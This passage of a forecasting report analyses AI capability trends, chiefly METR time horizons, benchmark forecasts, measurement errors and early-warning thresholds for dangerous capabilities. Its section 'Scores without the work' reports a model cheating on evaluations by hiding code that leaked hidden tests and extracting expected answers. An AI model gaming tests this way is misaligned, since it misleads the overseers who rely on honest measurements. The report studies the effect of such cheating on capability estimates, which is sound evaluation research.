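| 3.6 months (November 2026 report) | 10.1 times | 272 hours | autumn 2028 |
| 89 days (models since 2024) | 17 times | about 460 hours | spring 2028 |

The 131-day and 89-day rates come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). At the rate reported in November, the best public model would have a horizon of nearly seven working weeks a year later, compared with a little over two at the older seven-month rate. The ratio between the two forecasts triples every year, so it is more than nine after two years. An error in the starting figure, by contrast, changes every forecast by the same proportion. If the true horizon today were 20 hours instead of 27, every later forecast would be 26% lower.

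### Forecasting a benchmark score in two steps

In February 2025, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues set out to forecast agents' scores on particular benchmarks, which a time horizon doesn't provide. They focused on the best agent available at a given date, because that agent determines what work people can automate and which new risks arise.

Their method first predicts a model's general ability z from its release date x, and then predicts its benchmark score y from its general ability:

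z = cx + d

y = 1/(1 + e^−(ez + f))

(The e that multiplies z in the exponent is a fitted constant, like c, d and f.) They fitted the straight line only to models that beat every earlier model. They fitted the S-shaped curve to all the models because they expected the relationship between general ability and score to be the same for weak and strong models.

The curve matters because steady progress in ability doesn't produce steady progress in scores. Suppose ability rises steadily, so that the odds of success quadruple every year. If agents score 20% now, their odds are 1 to 4, and their scores over the next three years will be 50%, 80% and 94%. A straight line through the first two scores, 20% and 50%, would correctly forecast 80% for the following year but 110% for the year after.

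Pimpale and colleagues tried two measures of general ability. One was the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose which of two models' replies they prefer. As in chess, a model gains more points for beating a highly rated opponent. The other was PC-1, the weighted combination of benchmark scores that best captures the differences between models. Earlier research had found that such a combination explains about 80% of the variation in scores.

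They then checked how well the method would have worked in the past. They divided 38 models with results on six benchmarks, mostly of knowledge and reasoning, into four roughly equal groups by release date. They fitted the formulas to the earliest group and predicted the second, then fitted them to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. They also tried predicting scores in a single step, and using the amount of training computation instead of the release date. The table shows the typical error, measured as root-mean-square error, in percentage points.

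| Starting from | Straight to the score | By way of Elo | By way of PC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | 11.9 | 19.7 | 10.5 |
| Release date | 12.5 | 9.5 | 8.2 |

Adding an intermediate step improved the forecasts in three cases out of four and made them much worse in the other. Pimpale and colleagues chose to forecast from release date through Elo, even though this method came second, because nearly all leading models have an Elo rating, while many lack the benchmark results needed for PC-1. The test included few leading models, and some forecasts covered only two months, so it gave little evidence about forecasts a year ahead.

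For the forecasts themselves, they ran 17 models as agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs, and Cybench, a set of computer security challenges. Every model had the same simple scaffold, with two ways to run code and a tool for editing files. Their "low-elicitation" forecasts used these results. Their "high-elicitation" forecasts added the best scores on public leaderboards, where teams had built scaffolds for a specific benchmark. Claude Sonnet 3.5, for example, repaired about 33% of the programs with the simple scaffold and 62% with the best public one.

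### How this relates to scaling laws

Both methods belong to a family of attempts to predict what a model can do from simpler facts about it. The best-known are scaling laws, which predict how a model's training will go from its size. One version, which Pimpale and colleagues used to compare models, is

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

where N is the number of adjustable parameters in the model, D is the amount of text in its training, and the other letters on the right are constants fitted to many training runs. L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next word of a text. A developer can use the formula to predict the loss of a model many times larger than any it has trained. But the loss doesn't reveal whether an agent built on the model will be able to repair a database.

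In 2024, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto introduced observational scaling laws, which relate training computation to benchmark scores without training new models. The method estimates each existing model's general ability from its published scores, relates that ability to training computation within each family of models, and then relates ability to performance on the benchmark of interest. The forecaster has to test some models from a new family before predicting the scores of the others.

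Pimpale and colleagues kept the two-step idea but replaced computation with the release date, since most leading developers no longer disclose how much computation they use. The date also reflects improvements in training methods, which computation alone would miss. But a forecast from dates assumes that developers will keep adding computation and improving their methods at about the same pace. METR's trend depends on the same assumption.

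Forecasts of this kind are also better at predicting models' combined performance on a large collection of tasks than their performance on single tasks. Pimpale and colleagues cite David Owen's earlier finding that training computation predicts the first but not the second.

### How the benchmark forecasts fared

Pimpale and colleagues forecast that by January 2026 the best agents would score 87% on SWE-bench Verified and models in a simple scaffold would score 54%. Claude Opus 4.5 had one of the highest scores at that time. Anthropic reported 80.9% when it released the model in November 2025, and the benchmark's maintainers measured about 74% in a minimal scaffold that offers only a command line. On Cybench, Anthropic reported about 82% for the same model.

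| Benchmark and elicitation | Forecast for January 2026 | Score reached | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, high | 87% | 81% | −6 points |
| SWE-bench Verified, low | 54% | 74% | +20 points |
| Cybench, high | 66% | 82% | +16 points |
| Cybench, low | 55% | no closely matching test | |
| RE-Bench, low | 0.73 | no closely matching test | |

The three scored forecasts have a root-mean-square error of about 15 points, about 1.5 times the 9.5 points in the test on past models. A larger error is unsurprising for forecasts made eleven months ahead.

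The most informative forecast error was for simple scaffolds. Pimpale and colleagues expected a clever scaffold to add 33 points, but it added about seven. A likely reason is that developers used reinforcement learning to train models to use tools and work through long tasks, so the models needed less help from the scaffold. Nearly all the models behind the forecast predated this training. Apollo Research, where some of the paper's authors worked, warned in its summary, *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, that the estimates might be too conservative for this reason.

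The forecast for the best agents was slightly too high instead. The S-shaped curve assumes that a perfect score is possible. If some tasks have faulty tests or unclear instructions, scores will level off sooner than the curve predicts. *AI 2027*, an influential scenario from April 2025 in which AI progress becomes explosive, was too high by a wider margin. It predicted a best score of 85% by the end of August 2025, but a commenter in tdo's thread pointed out that the best score was then about 75%.

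The forecast for RE-Bench, METR's collection of research engineering tasks in machine learning, is harder to score. Pimpale and colleagues predicted that agents' average score would reach 1, which matches human experts, around December 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from August 2025 to May 2033. METR now uses the tasks as part of its time-horizon measurements, which count every attempt as a success or a failure, so those results don't give the average score in the forecast. Kinniment and colleagues found in November 2026 that models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested on coding and optimization tasks. This is consistent with the central date, although the tasks aren't the same. But almost any outcome would have fallen inside an interval of nearly eight years, so the forecast deserves only modest credit.

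### How the time-horizon trend fared

Ziegler and colleagues estimated that the best models of March 2025 had a time horizon of about 50 minutes, and that this horizon was doubling about every seven months. They also said the trend may have sped up in 2024. The forum post *METR Time Horizons*, from early 2026, puts the faster rate at one doubling every three to five months, based on only six models. The table extends both trends from the 50-minute figure, using four months for the faster one.

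| Date and model | Seven-month doubling | Four-month doubling | METR's measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025, GPT-5 | 1.4 hours | 2.0 hours | 2.3 hours |
| November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.8 hours | 3.3 hours | 4.8 hours |
| February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.5 hours | 5.6 hours | about 12 hours |
| November 2026, best public models | 6.0 hours | 27 hours | up to 27 hours |

The headline trend, based on the whole record since 2019, was much too slow. It would have put the horizon at six hours in November 2026, less than a quarter of the measured figure. The faster rate, based on only the six most recent models, was almost exactly right, though METR had mentioned it only as a possibility. Few forecasters would have relied on so small a sample beforehand, and so close a match was partly luck. A doubling time of three months would have given 85 hours, and one of five months would have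 given 13.

The last two rows also show why it is risky to compare results from different sets of tasks. The February figure of 12 hours came from the old tasks and had a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, while the November figure of 27 hours came from new and harder tasks. So although the two figures imply a doubling time of nearly eight months, more than twice what METR reports, they aren't evidence of a slowdown.

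Changing the tasks can change the estimates even for models that have already been tested. For *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228 and tested 14 models again. The estimated time horizon for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214. Because older models now looked weaker and newer ones stronger, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

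Some forecasters expected faster growth than the seven-month trend, and not all of them were right. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had found the arguments for very fast progress in 2025 reasonably compelling. Such progress might have meant a horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5 reached a little over two hours, and Greenblatt estimated that the doubling time in 2025 was about 135 days. Extending GPT-5's horizon to November 2026 gives about 25 hours at that rate, or 11 hours at the historical doubling time of 210 days.

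In January 2026, Cotra, who works at METR, made a forecast for the end of that year with a median of 24 hours, a 20% chance of less than about 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40. When Claude Opus 4.6 came out at about 12 hours only weeks later, Cotra judged the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). In November, METR reported 27 hours, close to the original median. If the new tasks are a fair continuation of the old ones, the forecast was good and Cotra overreacted to a single noisy measurement.

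*METR Time Horizons* predicted a slowdown. According to the post, horizons were then growing tenfold a year because developers were rapidly spending more on reinforcement learning. Once this spending took up a sizable share of their computing budgets, developers could no longer multiply it so quickly, and horizons would go back to doubling every seven months in 2026 or 2027. The doubling time in November 2026 was 3.6 months, which shows no sign of a slowdown yet, though the prediction still has a year to come true.

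### Has progress accelerated?

Whether to extend a long trend or a short one depends on whether the pace of progress has really changed. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) looked for such a change in four measures: METR's time horizons, the Epoch Capabilities Index, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and one built from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine learning problems.

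For each measure, Epoch AI fitted eight curves to the results available at a given date, used them to predict the next six months of results, and then repeated this from later dates. The simplest curve was a straight line, which for time horizons means a constant doubling time. Others bent upwards, and one became infinite at a definite date. Testing the curves on later results is a good way to choose between them, because a flexible curve can fit past results closely and still predict badly.

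The straight line predicted less accurately than alternatives on three of the four measures. The best predictions came from two separate lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which developers began to release in 2024. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other upward-bending curves did nearly as well, so Epoch AI couldn't determine a precise rate of growth. This is a serious problem for forecasters, because curves that are almost indistinguishable over six months can be far apart after three years.

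All three measures that accelerated concentrate on programming and mathematics, which developers have worked especially hard on and which suit reinforcement learning. WeirdML V2, which showed no acceleration, gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, unlike the conditions recent training has emphasized. It also had only about a year of results from before the reasoning models, which could be too little to show a change. Still, the pattern suggests that a forecast based on time horizons shouldn't extend to work such as negotiating or judging a research plan, where success is hard to check.

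Later evidence points to a different cause of acceleration. METR staff with access to Anthropic's internal data found that capabilities at the company advanced about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the previous twelve months (discussed in Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). They attributed most of the continuing speed to AI doing AI research. The published measurement comes from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index. The investigators had to withhold most of the evidence they found informative, so outsiders can't check the explanation.

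Cotra works out how much help from AI such a doubling would require. Capabilities grow through larger amounts of computation and through better methods, which make each unit of computation go further. Let k be the growth rate due to computation and m the growth rate due to better methods. To double the total while k stays the same, the methods must improve at the rate

2(k + m) − k = k + 2m

If k and m were equal, this would be three times the old rate. Researchers also need computation for their experiments. If labour and computation matter equally for finding better methods, tripling the rate of discovery without more computation takes nine times as much labour. Cotra's range is four to nine times, rising to perhaps ten as the easier discoveries run out. If this is right, the pace of progress now depends on the abilities that forecasters are trying to predict, and a trend line fitted to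 years when people did nearly all the research could give forecasts that are far too low.

METR's public measurements don't show a second acceleration. The doubling time of 3.6 months in November was slightly longer than the 2.9 months METR had calculated in January for models released since 2024. The two figures come from different tasks and models, and Anthropic's most advanced models aren't public. But for now, the evidence for a second acceleration comes from a single company's largely confidential data.

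### Forecasts of benchmarks and forecasts of work

A forecast can predict benchmark results correctly but still be wrong about the work that the benchmark represents. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that this has happened with time horizons. Naam derived 80% horizons from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index and compared them with data that OpenAI and Google have published on how often AI completes research tasks inside each company. For the best model of September 2026, the derived horizon was 26.7 hours. This was 133 times the horizon from OpenAI's data and 177 times the horizon from Google's, which implies that those were about 12 and 9 minutes. OpenAI's horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted.

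The size of the gap depends heavily on the derived figure. METR's 27 hours is a 50% horizon. If the newest models' success declines with task length as GPT-5's did, the corresponding 80% horizon is about five hours, which is still 25 times OpenAI's figure.

Naam lists another possible objection to his argument, that some requests inside a company may be impossible as stated. Suppose this is true of 15% of requests of every length. To succeed on 80% of all requests, a model must then succeed on 94% of the possible ones (0.80/0.85). With the same curve, the 80% horizon drops from five hours to 54 minutes. A modest share of impossible requests could therefore explain much of the gap, but a more than fourfold difference would remain. METR has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole of their work than when a program scores it. METR's trend has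 been a fair guide to performance on self-contained technical tasks, but a forecaster who applied it directly to a research department would have greatly overestimated what agents could do there.

### Forecasting without asking the agent

None of these forecasts uses an agent's assessment of its own abilities, and no published study appears to have tested whether such assessments would improve a forecast about the agent's successors. The closest work, *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, examines the difficulty of questions rather than the abilities of later models.

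Such a study would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could rank the tasks that an agent failed by the chance of success it had stated beforehand, then check whether the next agent completes the highly ranked ones first. They could start with the 65 software repairs that GPT-5.2-Codex failed, out of the 100 for which Kaddour and colleagues collected its estimates. The 78 conjectures that GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra left unsettled would provide another test.

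The researchers would have to look at the ranking rather than the average estimate. If a later model completes 95% of the same repairs, Gemini 3 Pro's average estimate of 99% will look like a remarkable forecast, even though Gemini 3 Pro was only overestimating its own ability. The ranking would also have to beat the simpler method of counting how many other present agents complete each task. Tasks that some of them already complete are obvious candidates for the next agent, and researchers can identify these without any agent's estimates of its own ability.

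## How uncertain are these extrapolations?

Time horizons measure fairly reliably how fast agents have improved at self-contained software tasks. They are much less reliable for estimating the exact length of task an agent can complete, or how agents will perform on ordinary work or on tasks longer than those tested. Some errors are as likely to make a forecast too high as too low, so they only widen its range. Others bias it in one direction, and more data of the same kind won't remove them.

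An error that affects every model equally leaves the growth rate unchanged but shifts the forecast dates. If METR's horizons are all too high by a factor c, the date at which agents reach any given horizon is too early by

months = T · log₂ c

where T is the doubling time. At the 3.6-month doubling time of November 2026, horizons that are twice too high make the forecast dates 3.6 months too early. An error that grows or shrinks from one model to the next also changes the estimated growth rate, so it does more damage the further ahead the forecast looks.

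### How long does a task take a person?

METR treats the human time for each task as exact, although the figure may come from a few successful attempts or an expert's guess. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in these times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, and the confidence intervals for the horizons widened by 14%. METR builds its own intervals by resampling task families, tasks and attempts (METR, 2026), which accounts for chance in the choice of tasks and in the agent's runs but not for errors in the human times.

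A systematic error in the recorded times would matter more. If they were all too long or too short by as much as people's times typically differ from one another, horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3. METR's figure of 27 hours could then really be 12 hours or 62. A 10% error in the doubling time would change a one-year forecast by 20% to 30% and a three-year forecast by a factor of about two.

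One known bias makes horizons too low. METR averages only the times of successful attempts, which leaves out people who gave up. Suppose two people finish a task in two hours and four hours, and two others give up after eight. The recorded time is 2.8 hours, the geometric mean of the two successes, but the typical person in this group needs more than four. ErnestScribbler found that taking failed attempts into account raises horizons by 28% to 47%. On the other hand, METR believes that its times are probably too long for an expert doing the same work in an ordinary job, because the people it paid knew little about each task's background. Times that are too long make horizons too high, so the net bias depends on whether AI agents are being compared with an experienced employee or a new contractor.

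ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, a bias that might change the growth rate. Suppose the people who timed the one-hour tasks were average, but those who timed the 16-hour tasks were twice as fast. An average professional would then need 32 hours for the longer tasks. Agents that progressed from the one-hour tasks to the longer ones would have doubled their horizon five times instead of four, so a measured doubling time of 3.6 months would really be 2.9 months. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data that would settle this.

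### Are equal steps equally hard?

On METR's chart, every tenfold increase in horizon covers the same distance. METR's method also assumes that every doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for agents. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on results from 228 tasks and 26 models by replacing the straight-line relationship with a flexible curve. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

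The flexible curve predicted results on unfamiliar families of tasks better than the straight line on all 12 measures that Nguyen and Fithian tried. It substantially changed the estimates for six models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, moving some outside METR's 95% confidence intervals, but it barely affected the strongest models. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these estimates matched METR's horizons almost perfectly. METR's chart therefore seems to track ability well, even though "minutes of human work" is a misleading label for part of the scale.

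For a forecaster, the main problem is what happens beyond 30 hours, where there are no tasks in this set. If each doubling of task length adds difficulty s, and agents' ability rises by r a month, then the horizon doubles every

T = s/r months

Halving s would halve the doubling time even if agents kept improving at the same rate. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect longer tasks to stay on the same line, which could become steeper or flatter.

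Cotra gives a reason it might become flatter. A one-hour debugging task is almost impossible to divide among several people, but a project lasting many months usually consists of smaller jobs. If agents could divide any large project into 80-hour pieces and complete each one, their horizon would have no obvious upper limit. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because dividing up a six-month project well enough might itself be a two-month task. Long projects could also become harder than the line predicts if small misunderstandings accumulate from one piece to the next.

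### One past and several futures

The shape of the trend would still be uncertain if the scale were perfectly even. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four growth models to METR's data. The models fit almost equally well and give similar estimates for the past, but their forecasts differ greatly.

For example, two futures could both start at 27 hours with a doubling time of 3.6 months. In one, the doubling time stays constant, while in the other, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

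| Time from November 2026 | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% faster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 270 hours | 390 hours |
| 2 years | 2,700 hours | 37,000 hours |
| 3 years | 28,000 hours | no limit |

After a year the two forecasts differ by a factor of 1.4, much less than the uncertainty in METR's recent measurements of individual models. The data could not clearly distinguish the curves until the forecasts were already far apart.

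Horizons at other levels of reliability are less certain than the usual 50% figure. METR calculates them all from the same curve:

horizon at success rate p = h · (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

Here h is the 50% horizon and β again measures how steeply success falls, but now against the natural logarithm of time, so GPT-5's β is about 0.8. METR (2026) warns that this curve can't fit its top and bottom separately, so an agent that gets better at very long tasks can appear to get worse at short ones. For example, if such an improvement raises h from four hours to six and lowers β from 0.8 to 0.6, flattening the curve, the 80% horizon falls from 42 minutes to 36, even if the agent does just as well as before on every short task. Moss thinks the 80% horizons are wrong by about a factor of ten. They are therefore weaker evidence of when agents will be dependable than their precision suggests.

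### Running out of hard tasks

A test can locate an agent's limit only if it includes tasks beyond that limit. Of the 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take a person more than eight hours, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 14 on at least some attempts. Its estimated time horizon ranges from about 5 to 66 hours, which Cotra attributes to the test having few tasks left that the model can't do. The human completion times for the longest tasks are also more often guesses, so the measurement is weakest on the tasks most needed to test the newest models.

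Suppose an agent attempts 20 different tasks that each take a person 30 hours, and completes 18 of them. The 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from 68% to 99%. If its success declines with task length as GPT-5's did, its estimated horizon is about 450 hours, but anything from about 80 hours to nearly 7,000 is consistent with the result. The upper end is so high because the estimate depends on just two failures. One faulty task that nobody could complete would change the estimate greatly.

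Adding harder tasks solves the problem for a while. In January 2026, METR (2026) increased its number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. By March, Cotra guessed that agents' true horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, and expected colleagues to struggle to build tasks that would still be hard enough by then. Kinniment and colleagues produced a harder set by November, but the work is slow and expensive. Timing two people on each of 50 tasks that take 40 hours would require 4,000 hours of skilled labour, about two years of full-time work for one person.

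Testers can also overestimate progress if they choose new tasks because current agents fail them. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of completing each of 100 tasks, and a tester keeps only the tasks it fails on its first attempt. About 50 tasks remain, and the model's score on them is 0%. On a second attempt, the same model would complete about half of them, so a later model of equal ability would also score about 50% and appear much better. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) lists filtering tasks by outcome as one way to bias estimates from repeated runs. Testers can avoid this mistake by rerunning the older models on the final set of tasks.

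### Scores without the work

An agent can also pass a test without doing the task. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same kind of scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one case, the model's intermediate submissions concealed code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

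METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended almost entirely on how it counted these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

Each way of scoring the cheating attempts has a different flaw. Counting them as failures makes the horizon estimate too low if the model could have completed some of the tasks honestly. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. Excluding those attempts left METR with no results on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement.

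METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol wasn't far beyond other leading models, relying on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend. This is a reasonable way to judge one model, but an estimate based partly on the trend isn't independent evidence that the trend continues.

METR believes that the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of a task can also affect how much models cheat, so a clearer prohibition might have produced a more usable result. Undetected cheating makes measured horizons too high and is harder to correct for. The doubling time will still be about right if reviewers miss the same small share of cheating for every model, but measured horizons will grow faster than real ability if newer models cheat more or hide it better.

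### The same model with better tools

Poor elicitation makes an agent look weaker than it is. METR tries to limit this by choosing a scaffold for each model using a small practice set, fixing failures that have nothing to do with ability, and checking that the model had enough tokens. But nobody can show that a better scaffold doesn't exist. No published study appears to have measured how much the best possible elicitation would raise current models' horizons.

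The software repair scores in the previous section allow a rough estimate of how much a better scaffold lengthens a model's time horizon. If success rates fall with task length as steeply as GPT-5's do, Claude Sonnet 3.5's rise from 33% in a simple scaffold to 62% in the best public one is equivalent to multiplying its time horizon by 4.4. Claude Opus 4.5's rise from 74% to 81% is equivalent to multiplying its time horizon by 1.6. The public scaffolds were built for this benchmark, so the factors may be smaller on other work.

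The shrinking gap creates a second problem. Someone who had tested both models only in a simple scaffold would have overestimated the growth in their best performance by a factor of 2.7 (4.4/1.6), because part of the apparent progress came from the newer model needing less help. This probably affects METR's measurements less, since METR adapts the scaffold to the model. The gap could also widen again if developers invent a much better way to coordinate many agents, which would suddenly give existing models new abilities without further training.

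A test with a fixed computing budget gives a forecast only for agents with that budget. As computing gets cheaper, users will be able to give the same model more of it.

### What can a failed test establish?

Testers often want to show that an agent can't do something. If the chance of success on each attempt is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper limit for p is the value that would make such a run of failures happen only 5% of the time:

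p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

If an agent fails all 50 of its attempts at a task, its true success rate could still plausibly be as high as about 6%. A rate that low may be reassuring if the agent gets one attempt, but not if it gets many. With a 1% chance per attempt, the probability of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

| Failures in a row | Highest plausible success rate | Chance of a success in the next 100 attempts at that rate |
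|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | practically certain |
| 50 | 5.8% | 99.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |

A tester needs to observe many more than 100 failures to establish that 100 further attempts would probably all fail. This is rarely practical for a task that takes an agent several hours.

Repeated attempts at a task are also less independent than assumed in these calculations. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if each model's runs were independent and its chance of success depended only on a task's length, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs on a task would have been all successes or all failures. The actual figure was 83%. Some tasks are much easier or harder for a model than expected for their length, so the model tends to get the same result each time it attempts them.

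This weakens the evidence from failures. Suppose the 50 failed attempts are five attempts at each of ten tasks, and results on the same task have a correlation of 0.6. Statisticians approximate the number of independent attempts as

n/(1 + (k − 1)ρ)

where k is the number of attempts per task and ρ is the correlation. Here that gives 50/3.4, or about 15 attempts, and the highest plausible success rate on tasks of this kind rises from 6% to 18%. Fifty different tasks would provide better evidence for the same number of runs.

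Correlation can also make repeated attempts less useful to the agent. An average success rate of 1% could mean that the agent has a 1% chance on every task, or that it always completes one task in a hundred and never completes the others. If it makes 100 attempts at a random task, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63% in the first case and 1% in the second. Repeated attempts also help only if someone can recognize the successful one and the failures do no harm.

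A run of failures is even weaker evidence about later models. If ability kept improving for a year at the rate METR measured in November 2026, and success on this kind of task responded as GPT-5's did, the odds of success would increase by a factor of about 6.5. If an agent's true success rate were 5.8%, its successor would succeed 29% of the time. If the true rate were 0.01%, the successor's rate would still be below 0.1%. A run of fifty failures is consistent with both true rates. Testers can distinguish the two cases with less effort by checking whether the agent completes parts of the task, or easier versions of it, although success at every part doesn't guarantee success at the whole.

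### From checkable answers to judgment

The acceleration Epoch AI found was concentrated in work whose answers a program can check, so a software forecast applied to a whole occupation will probably give dates that are too early.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers agents doing real research inside the company. The agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). A model with a 27-hour horizon should complete about 86% of METR's three-hour tasks if its success rate falls with task length the way GPT-5's does. A 46% success rate implies a horizon of about two and a half hours, roughly a tenth as long. The two figures may come from different models, but few forecasters would expect that alone to produce a tenfold gap.

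The results also varied greatly between kinds of research work. The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model for its users). If these tasks were equally long, the gap would match the effect of making a task about 20 times longer on GPT-5's curve. A forecast based only on task length therefore misses differences between kinds of work that are at least as important.

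Naam reports an even larger gap for 80% horizons. For the same models, estimates derived from benchmarks were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. But 80% horizons are especially uncertain, so the tenfold gap at 50% is probably the better guide to how far the estimates differ.

METR replies that other kinds of work have shown similar exponential trends, starting from different levels. If so, agents will be able to do the messier work too, but later. At the present doubling time, a tenfold gap means a delay of 12 months. But this assumes that the gap stays constant, and Naam argues that it is widening. The time a task takes humans may also be the wrong measure of difficulty for some work. Nguyen and Fithian cite an earlier METR study in which it had little relation to agents' success at understanding videos, and research by Mertens and colleagues that found it predicted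 success poorly across a wide range of economically useful tasks.

For some judgment tasks, forecasters don't yet have a trend to extend. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found no AI-designed evaluation useful, which gives forecasters a single data point near zero. That point doesn't show whether the models were close to producing something useful or far from it.

### When training changes

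Statistical intervals are worst at capturing the risk that developers will change how they train models. The intervals come from past data, so they cover a new method only to the extent that something similar has happened before. METR acknowledged this in its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model from late 2025, by limiting its risk forecast to six months and stating that it holds only if the trend doesn't break.

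If a trend breaks, a forecast's assumption that the trend will continue can quickly matter more than the forecast itself. METR found that the pace of progress at Anthropic had doubled, and *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times for that speedup. Suppose the old pace would have doubled the time horizon three times in a year, an eightfold increase. If horizon growth sped up in proportion, the increase would be about 15-fold at 1.3 times the old pace, 64-fold at twice the old pace and 512-fold at three times.

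METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that much of the evidence Anthropic withheld had several plausible interpretations. But forecasters can't wait until they are certain that a trend has broken, because growth would continue at the faster rate during a year spent collecting data to confirm it.

A crude way to allow for breaks in the trend is to count past ones. Since 2019, reasoning models have clearly changed the trend, and AI's contribution to AI research may have too. If breaks arrive at random, one or two in seven years suggest a 13% to 25% chance of another in any given year. Both of these developments sped progress up, but a shortage of computing power or money could slow it down, so forecasts should allow for breaks in either direction.

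### Comparing the errors

The next table converts the errors of known or estimated size into months, using a doubling time of 3.6 months. The scaffold and research rows are rough because they depend on GPT-5's curve.

| Source of error | Change in horizon | Change in forecast dates | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human times all off by the spread between people | 2.3 times | 4 months | Unknown |
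| Leaving out people's failed attempts | 1.3 to 1.5 times | 1 to 2 months | Horizons too low |
| A simple scaffold instead of the best one | 1.6 to 4.4 times | 3 to 8 months | Horizons too low |
| Counting cheating as success instead of failure | at least 24 times | at least 16 months | Horizons too high, unless the model could have done the work honestly |
| Applying software horizons to research in a company | about 10 times | about 12 months | Horizons too high |

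Because the horizon grows rapidly, a large error in it looks modest when converted into an error in dates. If the horizon doubled every seven months, as in METR's original trend, every figure in the third column would be almost twice as large.

Independent random errors partly cancel. If one typically changes a forecast by a factor of two and another by a factor of three, together they typically change it by a factor of 3.7. Two biases of the same sizes in the same direction change it by a factor of six. Testing more models averages out the random error in each measurement, but it doesn't correct human times that are consistently too short. METR would have to time more people on its existing tasks to correct those.

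## When does a test give warning early enough to act on?

A test gives early warning if it shows that a capability is coming while there is still time to respond. Even an accurate test may not do this. Suppose a developer wants to know in advance when its models will be able to carry out a serious cyberattack without help. It needs a precursor that models can do earlier and testers can measure, such as getting halfway through an attack on a simulated network. It also needs to know how far the precursor is from the full attack. Every leading model can write a working program, which hacking requires, but that doesn't show how close a model is to hacking a bank. The developer must then test often enough to find a model that can do the precursor but not yet the full attack. The time left must also be long enough to respond, whether by securing the model against theft or by repairing the software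 it could attack.

### How low must the alarm be set?

If progress follows a steady trend, simple arithmetic gives the level at which the alarm must sound. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a critical time horizon H, and horizons double every T months. The developer tests every G months and needs L months to respond. In the worst case, a model passes the alarm level just after a test, so nobody notices for G months, and the response takes another L months. The horizon meanwhile grows by a factor of 2^((L + G)/T). For the response to be ready in time,

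alarm level = H × 2^(−(L + G)/T)

If, hypothetically, the critical horizon were 160 hours, about a month of full-time work, with six months needed to respond and three months between tests, the warning threshold would have to be set at the horizon models reach nine months earlier. If horizons double every 3.6 months, nine months is 2.5 doublings, so the threshold would be 28 hours. At the older rate of one doubling every seven months, it could be 66 hours.

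| Time to respond | Gap between tests | Alarm level, 3.6-month doubling | Alarm level, 7-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1 month | 90 hours | 119 hours |
| 6 months | 1 month | 42 hours | 80 hours |
| 6 months | 3 months | 28 hours | 66 hours |
| 12 months | 3 months | 9 hours | 36 hours |

The best public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours by November 2026, so an alarm set at 28 hours would be about to go off. If a developer had expected the older rate and set its alarm at 66 hours, models improving at the present rate would go from the alarm level to the critical one in only 4.6 months. With three months between tests, the developer could have as little as 1.6 months to do six months of work.

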